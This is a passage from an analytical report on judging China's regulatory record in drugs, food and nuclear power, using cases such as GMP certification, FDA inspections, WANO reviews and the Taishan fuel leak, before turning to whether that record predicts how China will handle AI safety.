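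The most convincing episode involved makers of prepared herbal medicines, who had until 1 January 2008 to meet good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how drug factories run and document production. Only 300 of the 1,100 firms had done so. Zheng's successor, Shao Mingli, kept the deadline anyway and threatened the rest with prosecution. This suggests the regulator was serious, because one that cared only about appearances could have granted an extension and avoided angering 800 firms. Yang wrote only months later, too early to know how many of them closed.

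In the first half of 2007, companies withdrew 6,441 drug applications, 22% of the total, because they feared the agency's new emphasis on safety. Eight years later they withdrew 83% of the applications that needed trial data, so many companies had either gone back to filing weak evidence or never stopped.

Punishment can also make the next problem harder to detect. After the Changsheng vaccine scandal in 2018, the officials who had to resign included Bi, whom Pink Sheet called the flagbearer of drug reform. A local food official told Yasuda that regulators get all the blame and no praise, so on taking up a post "you just hope nothing happens on your watch". An official who thinks this way has good reason to delay bad news. A long list of punished officials is therefore evidence of past failure, but it may also mean fewer problems will be reported in future.

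### Telling a crackdown from routine inspection

Annual inspection totals don't show whether enforcement is steady or comes in campaigns. Suppose two provinces each have 14,400 food firms and visit every firm once a year. One makes 1,200 visits a month. The other makes 400 a month for ten months and 5,200 a month in the other two, when it runs a crackdown. Their annual totals would be identical. In the first province, a firm that cheats for ten months and complies for the two when it expects a crackdown has an 83% chance of being inspected while cheating. In the second, the chance is 28%.

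Monthly figures would show this, because the busiest month accounts for 8% of visits in the steady province and 36% in the crackdown province. Where a regulator publishes only totals, an outsider can look at the dates and findings. Crackdowns tend to start soon after a scandal or finish at a deadline, and most of their findings concern the additive or product in the news. Routine inspections find a mix of faults at a fairly constant rate. Analysts who count the CAC's enforcement actions against AI services need the same breakdown.

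Zheng's drive to make drug factories comply with GMP is an example of certification rushed to meet a deadline. About 1,000 firms passed between 1999 and 2002, while certification was voluntary. In August 2001 Zheng ordered every manufacturer to comply by 1 July 2004. Companies and local governments protested, and in 2003 he handed certification to the provinces, which wanted their own factories to stay open. The provinces certified nearly 5,000 firms in about a year, roughly twenty times the earlier rate. Provincial staff had little training and looked more at equipment than at how firms ran production.

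China had 6,984 drug companies in 1998 and more than 6,600 in early 2007, although Zheng implied in speeches that more than 4,000 had closed. Because new firms opened in the meantime, these totals do not give the exact number of closures, but Yang calls the claim a gross exaggeration.

The clean-up after Zheng is harder to classify. Yang writes that the agency ran no campaigns under Shao, but he also describes an 18-month drive. During it, the agency revoked 27 production licences and cancelled 157 GMP certificates, fewer than 3% of the certificates that firms had held in 2004. We would need figures for the following years to tell whether inspectors kept looking. Inspectors sometimes do keep looking for a problem long after a scandal. For example, melamine is still on the dairy inspectors' list 18 years after the milk scandal.

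### Too many farms to inspect

In *On Feeding the Masses*, Yasuda attributes China's food safety problems more to the country's size and variety than to corruption. China has 200 to 300 million farmers, many of whom work about half a hectare. Their produce passes through small traders, larger firms and wholesale markets, so a contaminant from one farm can reach many products. Safe food therefore requires every local government along the way to apply the same rules in the same way, but the Chinese system lets them adapt central orders. This freedom helped the economy grow because local officials wanted growth anyway, whereas food safety costs them money. His paper *Explaining Policy Failure in China* extends the argument, finding that China's way of governing by local experiment seems less robust in complex and ambiguous sectors.

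If 100,000 inspectors each visited two farms every working day, they would need four years to cover 200 million farms once. Having few inspectors per farm is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is lazy, since even a diligent one could not inspect every farm each year. Fewer, larger farms would be easier to inspect, but rural households are entitled to their plots, and companies that tried to push people off the land caused serious unrest.

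Size does not explain the worst cases, though. Sanlu was a single company, and it kept selling formula after its own tests found melamine. The Tianshui kindergarten had one kitchen, which inspectors visited every quarter. Yasuda's point about scale accounts well for hazards that nobody notices on the way from the farm, but his point about officials who fear blame better explains hazards that people know about and don't report.

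Frequent reorganisation is, on its own, almost no evidence of weak regulation, although Tam and Yang (2013), in *Food Safety and the Development of Regulatory Institutions in China*, count the uncertainty that government reforms create among the obstacles to safer food. An expert interviewed in Pharmaceutical Executive linked the drug regulator's many changes of name to the growth of the economy, but the changes came in 1998, 2003, 2008, 2013 and 2018, when each new government reshuffled its departments. A well-run agency would have gone through most of them too, so a reorganisation has a likelihood ratio near 1. An analyst learns more from what happened to the staff, as when the 2018 merger left only a few people in charge of food.

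### A nuclear regulator that looked weak

Xu Yi-chong, a professor at Griffith University in Australia, raised concerns about China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, in Global Asia (2012). The NNSA had 300 staff, compared with 4,000 at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The heads of the big state companies often held higher ranks than their regulators. The president of the China National Nuclear Corporation held the same rank as the head of the NNSA, but had a longer career and better connections. According to Dialogue Earth, Zhou Yun, a researcher at Harvard, argued in 2010 that the regulator had less authority because it sat under a ministry while the nuclear companies answered to the State Council.

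Staffing ratios depend on which reactors are counted. Dialogue Earth compared the NNSA's 300 people, who covered 11 operating reactors and 26 more on the way, with 2,000 regulators each in France and Japan, which each had just over 50 reactors. China had 27 regulators per operating reactor, but only 8 if the count includes the new ones, whose welds and concrete also need inspecting. Japan had nearly 40 per reactor, yet the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl happened there in 2011. Such counts may not treat technical support staff the same way, but an analyst who ranked the countries by them would have expected an accident in China before one in Japan.

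A decade later many of the worries remained. Andrews-Speed (2023), in *Nuclear Power in China*, describes staff with too little training and too much work, managers who seem able to ignore inspectors, and technicians who have reason not to point out faults. The government acknowledged 16 failures caused by human error in 2016, some involving "pressing the wrong buttons". Yet the fleet grew from 10 reactors in 2010 to 54 in 2022 without a serious accident. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *China’s Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima*, also found fragmented oversight, too few safety professionals and a weak safety culture, but no event above Level 1.

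Andrews-Speed, however, puts the recorded events at Levels 1 and 2. The rates assumed earlier were one event at Level 2 or above per 1,000 reactor-years in a badly run fleet and one per 10,000 in a well-run fleet. At those rates, exactly one such event by the end of 2020 would have been about seven times as likely in the badly run fleet. If there was none, the record rules out only the most pessimistic predictions, such as one event per 100 reactor-years, which would have left a chance of under 2% of having no such event by then.

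Better evidence comes from what the authorities refused. The State Council twice rejected a nuclear development plan because its pace might be unsafe. Five days after the Fukushima earthquake, it suspended approvals of new plants, ordered inspections of every existing one, and halted four approved projects that were about to start. The government later cut its 2020 capacity target from 80 gigawatts to 58. Weak demand for electricity also held nuclear power back in the mid-2010s, but the suspension came earlier, when powerful companies wanted to build.

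Provincial pressure also failed. From 2006 to 2011, Hunan province invested heavily in roads, power lines and water supply for a proposed nuclear plant at Taohuajiang, then used the investment to bargain for approval. When Xu wrote, Beijing had still not approved construction. Drug factories had done much better when their provinces lobbied Zheng.

The government's white paper *Nuclear Safety in China* (China Daily, 2019) lists independence first among the principles of its regulatory system, but the NNSA is not independent of the government, which also wants more reactors. It most needed protection from companies and provinces, and the State Council provided some. The NNSA's head was candid about the industry, saying publicly in 2010 that minor incidents were frequent and that human error caused about two-thirds of them. Foreign reviewers also helped, and an IAEA team found that by 2016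 China had carried out most of the changes recommended in 2010.

China's civil aviation regulator also did well without formal independence. The incident rate fell from 183.3 per million flight hours in 1994 to 28.4 in 2008. Some of the fall may be due to underreporting, since pilots who fear for their jobs report less, but crashes, which are hard to hide, also fell steeply. Yasuda attributes the improvement to trial projects that the aviation authority ran with help from Boeing and Airbus. Yang cites the aviation and coal-mine regulators as proof that the political system did not make the drug agency's failure inevitable. The coal example is weaker, because provinces were manipulating their counts of workplace deaths.

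### Which signs held up

| Sign | Drugs | Food | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator depends on firms or on local governments that profit from them | Predicted corrupt approvals | Predicted concealment | Companies and provinces pressed, but the State Council resisted |
| Too few staff | Predicted nominal checking | Fitted missed hazards, but no realistic number would be enough | Predicted a worse record than followed |
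| Low rank | Encouraged haste | Not tested | Predicted a worse record than followed |
| Frequent reorganisation | Little use | Little use, unless it cut food staff | Little use |
| Severe punishment | Proved past failure | Proved past failure and discouraged reporting | No comparable case |

A regulator's dependence on people who profit from the industry was the most reliable sign in the table. In drugs and food, this dependence was visible before the scandals. The nuclear regulator was also dependent, but it avoided the expected result because someone more powerful backed it. Staffing was a useful sign where the workload was impossible, as at the SFDA, but much less useful for comparing regulators that each had enough people to do some real checking.

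No sign in the table did as well as whether a regulator or its superiors had recently refused something that powerful firms or local governments wanted. Zheng gave way over GMP, and the makers of the 2010 dairy standards set limits for raw milk that the industry could already meet, but the State Council held out against the nuclear builders. The pattern may be less reliable than it looks, because it rests on a few cases chosen after their outcomes became known. Refusals are also easy to miss, because a regulator that quietly tells a company to wait may leave no public record.

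## Foreign inspectors, foreign buyers and peer reviews

Foreigners who find fault with a Chinese product often publish what they found, whereas outsiders may never hear about it when a Chinese regulator quietly stops a company. American inspectors visit Chinese drug plants that sell to the United States, border laboratories in several countries test Chinese food, and engineers from foreign utilities review Chinese reactors. Their careers don't depend on Chinese officials, so they have less reason to hide bad news than the hospital staff in Tianshui had. But they see each site briefly, and they go only where a Chinese firm wants something from abroad.

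### A plant nobody had inspected

Early in 2008 American hospitals reported severe allergic reactions and dangerous drops in blood pressure in patients injected with heparin, a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. The FDA, America's food and drug regulator, received reports of dozens of deaths, though it could not show that the drug had caused each one. The American company Baxter had sold the suspect heparin, whose active ingredient came from Changzhou SPL, a plant in Jiangsu province that another American firm controlled.

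The FDA had accepted the plant as a supplier without inspecting it because staff had confused it with a similarly named plant that the agency had already visited. China's drug regulator had not inspected it either, because the plant had registered as a chemical company, not a drug maker.

Somebody had added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered substance from animal cartilage that reportedly cost about a hundredth as much as heparin. The standard test measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting. The additive slowed clotting too, so it passed for heparin much as melamine passed for protein. Chemists found it only when they examined the structure of the molecules. FDA inspectors who visited Changzhou that February reported that the plant had no adequate way to evaluate its suppliers of crude heparin. An earlier visit could have found this weakness, but it would probably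 have missed the contaminant, which may have entered before the crude material reached the plant.

A careful buyer could not have taken the missing inspection as much of a warning. *Drug Safety* (Denigan-Macauley, 2020), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites the GAO's 2008 estimate that the FDA inspected about 8% of the foreign plants on its list that year. If that was a typical year, the average plant would have waited more than 12 years for a visit. Good and bad plants alike went uninspected, so the Changzhou plant's missing inspection had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

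FDA registration was no better as a sign. Denigan-Macauley explains that some foreign plants may register because customers in other countries mistake registration for approval. When the FDA set out to inspect foreign plants it had never visited, it found that about 40% of those assigned to its China Office in 2017 and 2018 were not subject to inspection. Some did not make drugs for the American market, and others had not shipped any in years.

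The FDA opened offices in China in 2008 to increase inspections, but ECA Academy's *FDA plans significant increase of GMP Inspections in China* judged that the agency had made little progress since.

### Twelve weeks' notice

FDA inspectors watch production, check procedures against records and give the plant's managers a list of faults. The agency then assigns one of three grades. "No action indicated" means inspectors found no faults or only trivial ones. "Voluntary action indicated" means the agency leaves the firm to correct the faults. "Official action indicated", the worst grade, means the faults are serious enough for the agency to act, for example with a public warning letter or an import alert, which lets border staff detain a plant's products.

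FDA inspectors almost always arrive unannounced in the United States, but for many years they usually gave notice in China. The FDA's China-based inspectors gave up to five days' notice but took part in only 27% of inspections there in 2018, according to Denigan-Macauley. Inspectors based in the United States did the rest and generally gave twelve weeks' notice. They usually relied on translators supplied by the plant, who were sometimes its own employees. They also made three-week trips with inspections booked back to back, so they could not easily stay longer at a plant if they became suspicious. Sweeney (2025), an FDA official, attributes the advance notice to visas, travel, translators, staff safety and cost.

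A manufacturer can clean a building, coach its staff and tidy or rewrite its records in twelve weeks, but it cannot replace an unsuitable building. Inspectors on announced visits should therefore be fairly good at finding bad equipment but poor at finding false records, which were the problem at the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng.

In an invented example, a careful plant gets the worst grade 5% of the time, with or without notice. A careless plant gets it 60% of the time at unannounced inspections and 30% of the time at announced ones. Starting from even odds, a plant that avoids the worst grade at an announced inspection has a 58% probability of being careful (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4). If the inspection is unannounced, the probability is 70% (a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4). Getting the worst grade despite twelve weeks' warning is strong evidence of carelessness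 and lowers the probability that the plant is careful to 14%.

In March 2022 the FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China, counting a visit as unannounced if the plant had 72 hours' notice or less. By May 2024 it had started 94 such inspections in India but only 16 in China, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). FDA officials blamed pandemic travel limits, a new visa process and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security. Seven of the nine inspectors' posts in the China office were also vacant in June 2024. The FDA did 167 drug inspections in China in fiscal 2019 and 90 in fiscal 2023. At the 2023 pace, it would take more than five years to visit each of the 487 Chinese plants subject to inspection that year.

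In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, including at food plants, and would clarify its rules so that inspectors refused hotels and cars arranged by the companies. It gave no target (Food Safety News, *FDA plans to increase inspections of foreign facilities; few details released*, 2025), but unannounced inspections in China have since increased. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, report that 19% of the China Office's 192 inspections in fiscal 2025 were unannounced, compared with 61% of the 114 it had done so far in fiscal 2026. That is about 36 surprise visits in all of fiscal 2025 and about 70 in only part of fiscal 2026. The trial was about 62% complete in March 2026 (Eglovitch, *FDA official*, 2026).

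Even when an inspection surprises the plant, the Chinese government may know about it in advance, because an inspector who flies in from the United States needs a visa. Inspectors who live in China avoid this problem, so the vacancies in the China office are more serious than one would expect from their number.

It is still unclear how much advance notice affects inspection results. An annual survey by EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, found that announced and unannounced inspections had similar outcomes in 2025. But EFPIA's members are mostly large companies that foreign inspectors visit constantly, and they have little to tidy up at short notice. Surprise would matter most for small suppliers, and a survey of EFPIA's members provides little information about them.

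### Why Chinese plants get good grades

FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* compares the outcomes of drug quality inspections in fiscal 2025, which ended that September.

| Region | Inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 702 | 23.5% | 54.8% | 21.6% |
| India | 207 | 22.2% | 59.9% | 17.9% |
| China | 163 | 27.6% | 64.4% | 8.0% |
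| Europe | 103 | 9.7% | 79.6% | 10.7% |

Chinese plants received the worst grade 13 times, far less often than American plants, and the difference is too large to be chance. It also seems at odds with the FDA's May 2025 announcement, which justified surprise inspections by saying that the agency found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States. That announcement covered food and medical devices as well as drugs and did not specify the years. For drugs in fiscal 2025, about 13% of inspections across all foreign regions ended in the worst grade, compared with 21.6% in the United States.

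Chinese plants may have improved. In fiscal 2018, according to RAPS, American and European sites scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than Chinese and Indian ones on the FDA's ten-point compliance scale, but several other factors could explain these scores.

One difference is notice, since most of the China Office's visits that year were announced. The reasons for visits also differ; some are routine and others are "for cause", after a complaint or a sign of trouble. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, which combines drugs and devices, lists 7 for-cause inspections out of 218 in China (3%) and 260 out of 2,740 in the United States (9%). If for-cause inspections ended in the worst grade 40% of the time and routine ones 10%, the American mix would produce that grade 13% of the time and the Chinese mix 11%. That would account for about two points of a gap of nearly fourteen, or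 perhaps more if drug inspections alone had a more lopsided mix.

An analyst should also want to know who inspected a plant, as well as what grade it got. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) analysed FDA inspections in India and China from 2014 to 2024, excluding inspectors with fewer than ten inspections in either country. One inspector found nothing wrong in 20 of 23 Chinese plants but found problems in almost half of the American plants. Three inspectors with a reputation for thoroughness gave Chinese plants a clean result only 7% to 11% of the time. If every visit had a 28% chance of a clean result, the FDA's rate for China in fiscal 2025, the chance of 20 or more in 23 would be less than one in 100 million. The first inspector may have had easier plants, and the committee was looking for extremes. The committee said it was considering whether bribery explained some of the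 variation, but its letter offered no direct evidence of that.

The committee also worried that the FDA was being lenient with Asian plants for fear of causing drug shortages. The share of for-cause inspections ending in the worst grade had fallen from 39.7% in 2019 to 17.8% in 2023. Some of the fall could have a harmless cause, such as inspectors having begun to follow up weaker leads. But the worry is reasonable, because although American inspectors are independent of the Chinese government, the FDA is not independent of the American hospitals that need the medicine.

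Comparisons over time are also difficult. Baker McKenzie's *FDA to enhance unannounced inspections of foreign manufacturing facilities* (2025) counts FDA inspections of drug and device plants in China. In fiscal 2022, 3 of 8 inspections ended in the worst grade (38%), compared with 23 of 227 in fiscal 2024 (10%). This does not mean Chinese factories became four times better in two years, because during the pandemic the FDA travelled only for urgent cases, which tend to be bad ones.

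Import alerts make Chinese plants look much worse than inspection grades do. Of the 75 new drug import alerts in fiscal 2024, 39% concerned sites in China, according to GMP Publishing. That is nearly four times China's share of the plants on the FDA's list, which was about 10% in January 2024. Chinese plants received 13 of that year's 105 warning letters, close to their share. Most of the alerts went to makers of over-the-counter products, many of which need no FDA approval before they go on sale. The FDA can also issue an alert after reviewing a firm's records, without sending an inspector. The alerts therefore probably cover small exporters that inspectors seldom visit, while the good grades describe better-known plants.

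None of these figures measures the medicine itself. Smith and Ham (2025), in a presentation with FDA data, warn that a site's compliance may not directly reflect the quality of its products. In the heparin case, an inspection would have found poor control of suppliers, but only a new test could detect the contaminant.

The FDA accepts some foreign regulators' inspections in place of its own. In fiscal 2025 it recognised 368 routine inspections of plants in the European Union and 24 in Britain, but none in China or India. A regulator that relies on another's reports must answer for the result if those reports are wrong, so an American decision to accept Chinese inspections would be stronger evidence of their quality than most statements of confidence. The lack of such a decision is weaker evidence, since these agreements take years to negotiate and politics can stop them.

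### Food at the border

Border checks test the product rather than the factory. The FDA publishes a list of the shipments it refuses. Countries in the European Union warn one another through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed, which has a public database. Japan's health ministry publishes individual violations. It also publishes, each year, the number of consignments from each country that were declared, tested and found in violation.

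China will appear near the top of most such lists simply because it sells a lot of food. The number of refusals is the product of three quantities:

refusals = shipments × share checked × share of checked shipments that fail

Suppose country A sends 100,000 shipments, officials check 1% of them, and 5% of those fail, which makes 50 refusals. Country B sends 10,000 shipments, officials check 4%, and 10% of those fail, which makes 40. A has more refusals even though its food is safer. Dividing refusals by trade volume gives 0.05% for A and 0.4% for B, which makes B look eight times worse. This exaggerates the difference because officials checked B's shipments at four times the rate. The failure rate among checked shipments, 5% for A and 10% for B, is a better measure. Only Japan's published figures make this rate straightforward to calculate, and even there officials choose many of the shipments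 they check because they expect problems.

Regulators may sample only a tiny share of imports. Miller and Zeta report that in fiscal 2025 the FDA reviewed nearly 75 million import lines across all product types and collected more than 25,000 samples, about one for every 3,000 lines.

Import alerts also distort the count of refused shipments. After the melamine scandal, the FDA ordered its staff to detain Chinese milk products without testing them unless the importer could show that they were free of melamine, so it could refuse a shipment for lack of a certificate. Refusals under such an order reflect the FDA's suspicions about a product and can continue long after exporters have fixed the problem. American counts also include refusals for missing labels and unregistered factories, which an analyst studying poisoning should exclude. The fairest comparison is of refusals for the same hazard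 among countries selling the same product to the same market, such as farmed shrimp from China, Vietnam and India.

Foreign laboratories share some of the blind spots of Chinese ones. They did not routinely test Chinese milk products for melamine before the scandal broke in September 2008. They then quickly found it in sweets and biscuits because they knew what to look for and, unlike Chinese laboratories, could not be ordered to keep quiet about the results.

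That advantage mattered in the winter of 2007 to 2008, when ten people in Japan fell ill after eating frozen dumplings from a factory in Hebei province. Japanese laboratories found a pesticide, methamidophos, at levels far too high to be farming residue. Chinese officials maintained that the poisoning had probably not happened in China. Then people in China fell ill after eating dumplings that the manufacturer had recalled. In 2010 Chinese police arrested a former factory worker who had injected the poison over a grievance about pay. The Japanese evidence had correctly indicated the source, and Chinese consumers would probably not have produced it on their own.

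Food for export can also be systematically safer than food for the home market. Foreign supermarkets audit their suppliers and pay more. Chinese authorities register exporters separately and have a national reputation to protect. The government has acknowledged the difference by promoting a scheme under which firms sell goods in China that are made on the same production lines, to the same standards and of the same quality as their exports. The scheme, which the State Council encouraged firms to use in 2020, would have little purpose if food for the two markets were already the same.

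A low refusal rate is good evidence that China can produce safe food under pressure from buyers, but poor evidence about the food in a county market in Gansu. A high rate would be more alarming, because it would suggest that even the more careful producers were failing.

### What reactor operators tell each other

Foreigners see nearly every nuclear power plant. The industry founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, reasoning that an accident anywhere would damage every operator. All commercial operators belong to it, including the Chinese ones.

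For a peer review, WANO sends a team of experienced staff from other operators to a plant for two or three weeks. They watch crews in the control room and on the simulator, follow maintenance jobs and compare what they see with WANO's written objectives. They list the plant's strengths and the areas it needs to improve, and WANO gives the plant an overall grade. Another team later checks progress. Plants normally get a full review about every four years, and new reactors get one before they start up.

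WANO keeps its review reports and grades confidential. This makes plant staff more likely to admit mistakes to colleagues and lets reviewers be blunter, but outsiders learn only that a review took place and seldom what it found. Ding and Li counted 29 WANO review activities in China from 2016 to 2018 and 3 by the IAEA, so the foreigners who know the most about China's plants are mostly WANO reviewers, whose findings are confidential.

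A WANO review has a likelihood ratio near 1, because every operator has them. Volunteering for extra monitoring is slightly stronger evidence. Two units at the Qinshan plant, on the coast south of Shanghai, joined WANO's first trial of closer performance monitoring, which ran from December 2020 to April 2022, according to WANO's *Pursue Excellence and Exceed Limits for a Brighter Future*. The article comes from the Chinese operator, but WANO would know if the claim were false.

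WANO also collects performance indicators. China Daily's *19 CNNC nuclear power units anticipated to achieve full marks* (2022) describes 14 individual indicators and a composite index, which cover nuclear safety, power generation, equipment reliability and industrial safety. One of the best known is the rate of unplanned automatic shutdowns, which WANO scales to 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year:

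rate = unplanned automatic shutdowns × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation

A reactor that shut itself down once in 8,000 hours scores 0.875. One year of data is weak evidence about a single reactor, because a unit that averages one such shutdown every two years still has about a 61% chance of none in any given year. Across a fleet of fifty, unplanned shutdowns are common enough for the figures to be informative. This makes the indicators more useful than the accident record, since serious events are too rare to count.

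Ding and Li found that the share of Chinese indicators better than WANO's top-quartile mark had nearly doubled since 2008. The best quarter of the world's units reach that mark, so an average fleet would beat it on about a quarter of its indicators. Because the mark moves as other countries improve, the trend suggests that Chinese operators improved relative to operators elsewhere. Some of the gain may come from the fleet's age, since most Chinese reactors are new and their equipment has had little time to wear out. Comparing them with other countries' reactors at the same age would be a fairer test.

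The announcement in China Daily is weaker evidence. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) expected full marks on the composite index for 19 of its roughly two dozen units, but CNNC chose what to announce. The index also cannot distinguish a good plant from an excellent one once both reach the maximum score. Operators supply the underlying data, and if managers' bonuses depend on the index, those managers have the same incentive as provincial leaders under a death ceiling.

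Outsiders would learn more from a ranking that included the bad plants. Ding and Li record that a ranking appeared in 2012 and its publishers then withdrew it.

The IAEA reviews regulators as well as plants, and says more in public. The team that examined China's nuclear regulator in 2025 included 20 senior regulators from 17 countries, among them the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A host would struggle to win over such a mixed group. The IAEA announced that the team had found significant progress and had encouraged improvements in the rules and guidelines for nuclear safety inspections and emergency preparedness. That criticism makes the praise more credible, but the wording is too general for an outsider to tell how bad the inspections were.

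### Taishan

In June 2021 CNN reported that the French company Framatome had written to the US energy department about an "imminent radiological threat" at Taishan, a nuclear plant in Guangdong province. The news reached the public through an export-control request. Framatome, which had designed the reactor and supplied its fuel, wanted American technical help, but the United States had restricted the transfer of such help to the plant's majority owner, the state company China General Nuclear (CGN).

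Some of the fuel rods, the metal tubes that hold the uranium, had developed leaks, and radioactive gas was building up in the reactor's cooling water. China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, replied that about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged. That is less than 0.01%, and the plant was designed to cope with damage to 0.25%, or about 150 rods. The NNSA said nothing had leaked outside. It denied Framatome's allegation that it had raised the permitted radiation levels around the plant to keep the reactor running, and said it had reviewed only a limit on gas in the cooling water.

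The French utility EDF, which owned 30% of the plant, said in July that under its procedures in France it would have shut the reactor down to investigate. CGN shut it down on 30 July and did not restart it until August 2022.

Reactors in other countries have also run with a few damaged fuel rods, so the leak itself is weak evidence about safety practice at Taishan. The decision to keep running is more informative. A cautious operator might have made it while the gas stayed within its limits, but the French partner, which knew the design well, would not have. The silence about the leak is the strongest evidence of the three. The gas had been rising since October 2020, when EDF first heard of it, and the public learned of it eight months later from a leaked letter. If Framatome had not needed an American permit, the fuel leak might have stayed private until the next refuelling, and the published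 accident record would not have shown it.

EDF also kept quiet for those eight months. Fonterra, Sanlu's foreign shareholder, had been similarly slow to speak up. A foreign shareholder has better access than any inspector, but it has money in the business and must go on working with its Chinese partner. Outsiders who rely on foreign shareholders for information should expect to hear about problems late.

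Foreign contractors can also be a source. Qinshan's first reactor stood idle for more than a year from mid-1998 while the American company Westinghouse repaired damaged parts inside the reactor vessel. A foreign firm hired for repairs like these learns what broke, though its contract usually forbids it to disclose this.

### The firms that need outsiders

Most Chinese reactors have no foreign shareholder, most food producers do not export, and most drug makers do not sell to the United States. The FDA's list included 487 Chinese plants in 2024, while China had more than 6,600 drug companies in 2007. One figure counts plants and the other counts companies, but the list probably covers less than a tenth of the industry.

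Suppose it covers 7% of the country's plants, and that 92% of those are acceptable, as the grades for fiscal 2025 would suggest at face value. Without an assumption about the other 93%, the national share of acceptable plants could be anywhere from about 6%, if every unseen plant is bad, to more than 99%, if every one is good. The range would be just as wide even if the inspectors made no mistakes.

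A good inspection result among exporters means different things depending on why those firms are careful. If they were already careful before they began to export, the result implies little about other firms. If foreign inspection made them careful, other firms are probably worse, but the result also shows that Chinese firms improve under pressure. Exporters making up a tenth of the industry could then spread better habits as their staff change jobs. To tell which explanation is right, an analyst would need to know what the exporters were like before they began to export.

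The FDA's inspections of plants named in new drug applications come closest to providing this. It made 36 such inspections in China in fiscal 2025. Some of those plants had supplied the American market for years, but others were applying for the first time, and their faults would show how firms operate when they have answered only to Chinese inspectors. But even these firms thought they could pass, so they are a biased sample. A foreign laboratory could get a better one by buying the same company's tablets from shops in Shanghai and Chicago and comparing them, which would not require permission to enter the factory.

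## Does China's record in other industries predict how it will handle AI?

So far the milk, vaccine and reactor cases have served to test ways of reading evidence. Some American analysts use such cases as a forecast. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security gave it its best-known form in Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

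1. China has handled dangerous technologies badly.
2. The causes lie in its political system.
3. The same causes act on Chinese AI.
4. So AI accidents are likeliest in China.

### The argument from track record

Drexel and Kelley mainly argue that the Communist Party suppresses reports of disasters to protect itself from criticism, so the public cannot demand change and business owners who cut corners rarely answer for it. They call the result "disaster amnesia". Officials who discover a problem also hide it from their superiors, which lets it grow. In the 1990s local officials suppressed early reports that people were catching HIV by selling blood or receiving transfusions, and at least a million people became infected. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat, yet it did not acknowledge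 that COVID spread between people until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in Wuhan.

Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley argue that this ambition adds to the danger because challengers usually take more risks than incumbents. They also cite surveys in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, published in August 2023, Kelley conceded that optimism is not dangerous in itself, but she worried that people are optimistic because they never hear about failures, which leaves them no reason to become more careful. She added that whistleblowers have essentially no protection.

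Drexel and Kelley anticipate two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does. They reply that much of this regulation aims only to keep companies obedient to the government and able to compete with Western firms. The second is that Chinese models are less advanced and so less dangerous. They reply that engineers can steal or copy an advanced model and strip out its safety features.

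Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, later put more weight on local government. Provinces flouted environmental rules to boost growth in the 1990s and 2000s, and many places ignored basic safety protocols while enforcing the zero-Covid policy. The central government now wants AI to reach 70% of the economy and society within two years, and Colville expects that target to take priority over safety when the two conflict. His example is Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 of them by 2027. Within months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan.

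Colville's version is easier to check because he identifies who would cut corners and why. If he is right, safety practice should be worst where a developer matters most to its city's economy.

### More accidents, or worse ones

The track record bears on two separate claims, that accidents happen more often in China and that they do more damage there because officials hide them. HIV, SARS and COVID are evidence for the second claim. Drexel and Kelley also write that Chinese AI had not yet produced a crisis, but predict that the response to one would be calamitous. Some of their other examples, such as the famine of 1959 to 1961 and the one-child policy, resulted from decisions by the country's leaders rather than from accidents, so they are weak evidence about how carefully an engineer tests a model.

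There is strong evidence that bad news is slow to become public. Some of it comes from the Sanlu and Tianshui cases, and some from industries with good records, as with the airline pilot who feared for his job and the fuel leak at Taishan. These are only the cases that became public. Two foreign companies, Fonterra and EDF, also kept quiet.

### Which industries count

Whether accidents seem more frequent in China depends heavily on which industries an author picks. Food, drugs and chemicals look bad. Explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people in 2015, and an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui killed 78 in 2019. Nuclear power and aviation look good. Of the ten ways to choose three of these five industries, seven give a mostly bad record and three a mostly good one.

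Adding high-speed rail brings the count to three industries with good records and three with poor ones. After the 2011 collision near Wenzhou, which killed 40 people, the government lowered train speeds and paused approvals of new lines. The network has since grown several times over without another collision on that scale, but Drexel and Kelley list Wenzhou among the disasters whose reforms had little effect on safety. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six industries, ten now give a mostly good record.

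A simple tally of industries with good and bad records would not answer the question, and a list compiled from memory will lean towards the bad ones because scandals make industries famous. It is better to fix a rule before looking at the results, such as including every industry in which one failure can kill a hundred people. Food would probably still qualify. So would dams, which would make China's record look much worse, since the Banqiao dam collapse of 1975 killed tens of thousands and the government kept it secret for many years.

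An industry's safety record can also change over time. Chinese airlines crashed often in the early 1990s and rarely a decade later. Even in food, Yasuda thinks that conditions have improved since the melamine scandal, because suppliers now take more responsibility and consumers know more. This is evidence against the claim that nobody in China learns from disasters. Yasuda still expects breakdowns, because local and central governments coordinate so poorly.

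### Is the political system the cause?

The same party governs China's dairy and nuclear industries, so one-party rule cannot by itself explain why the dairy industry poisoned children and the nuclear industry has had no serious accident. Food regulation also varies by province. When Yasuda studied Shanghai, its food regulators were highly professional and worked closely with producers, but other provinces struggled to copy them.

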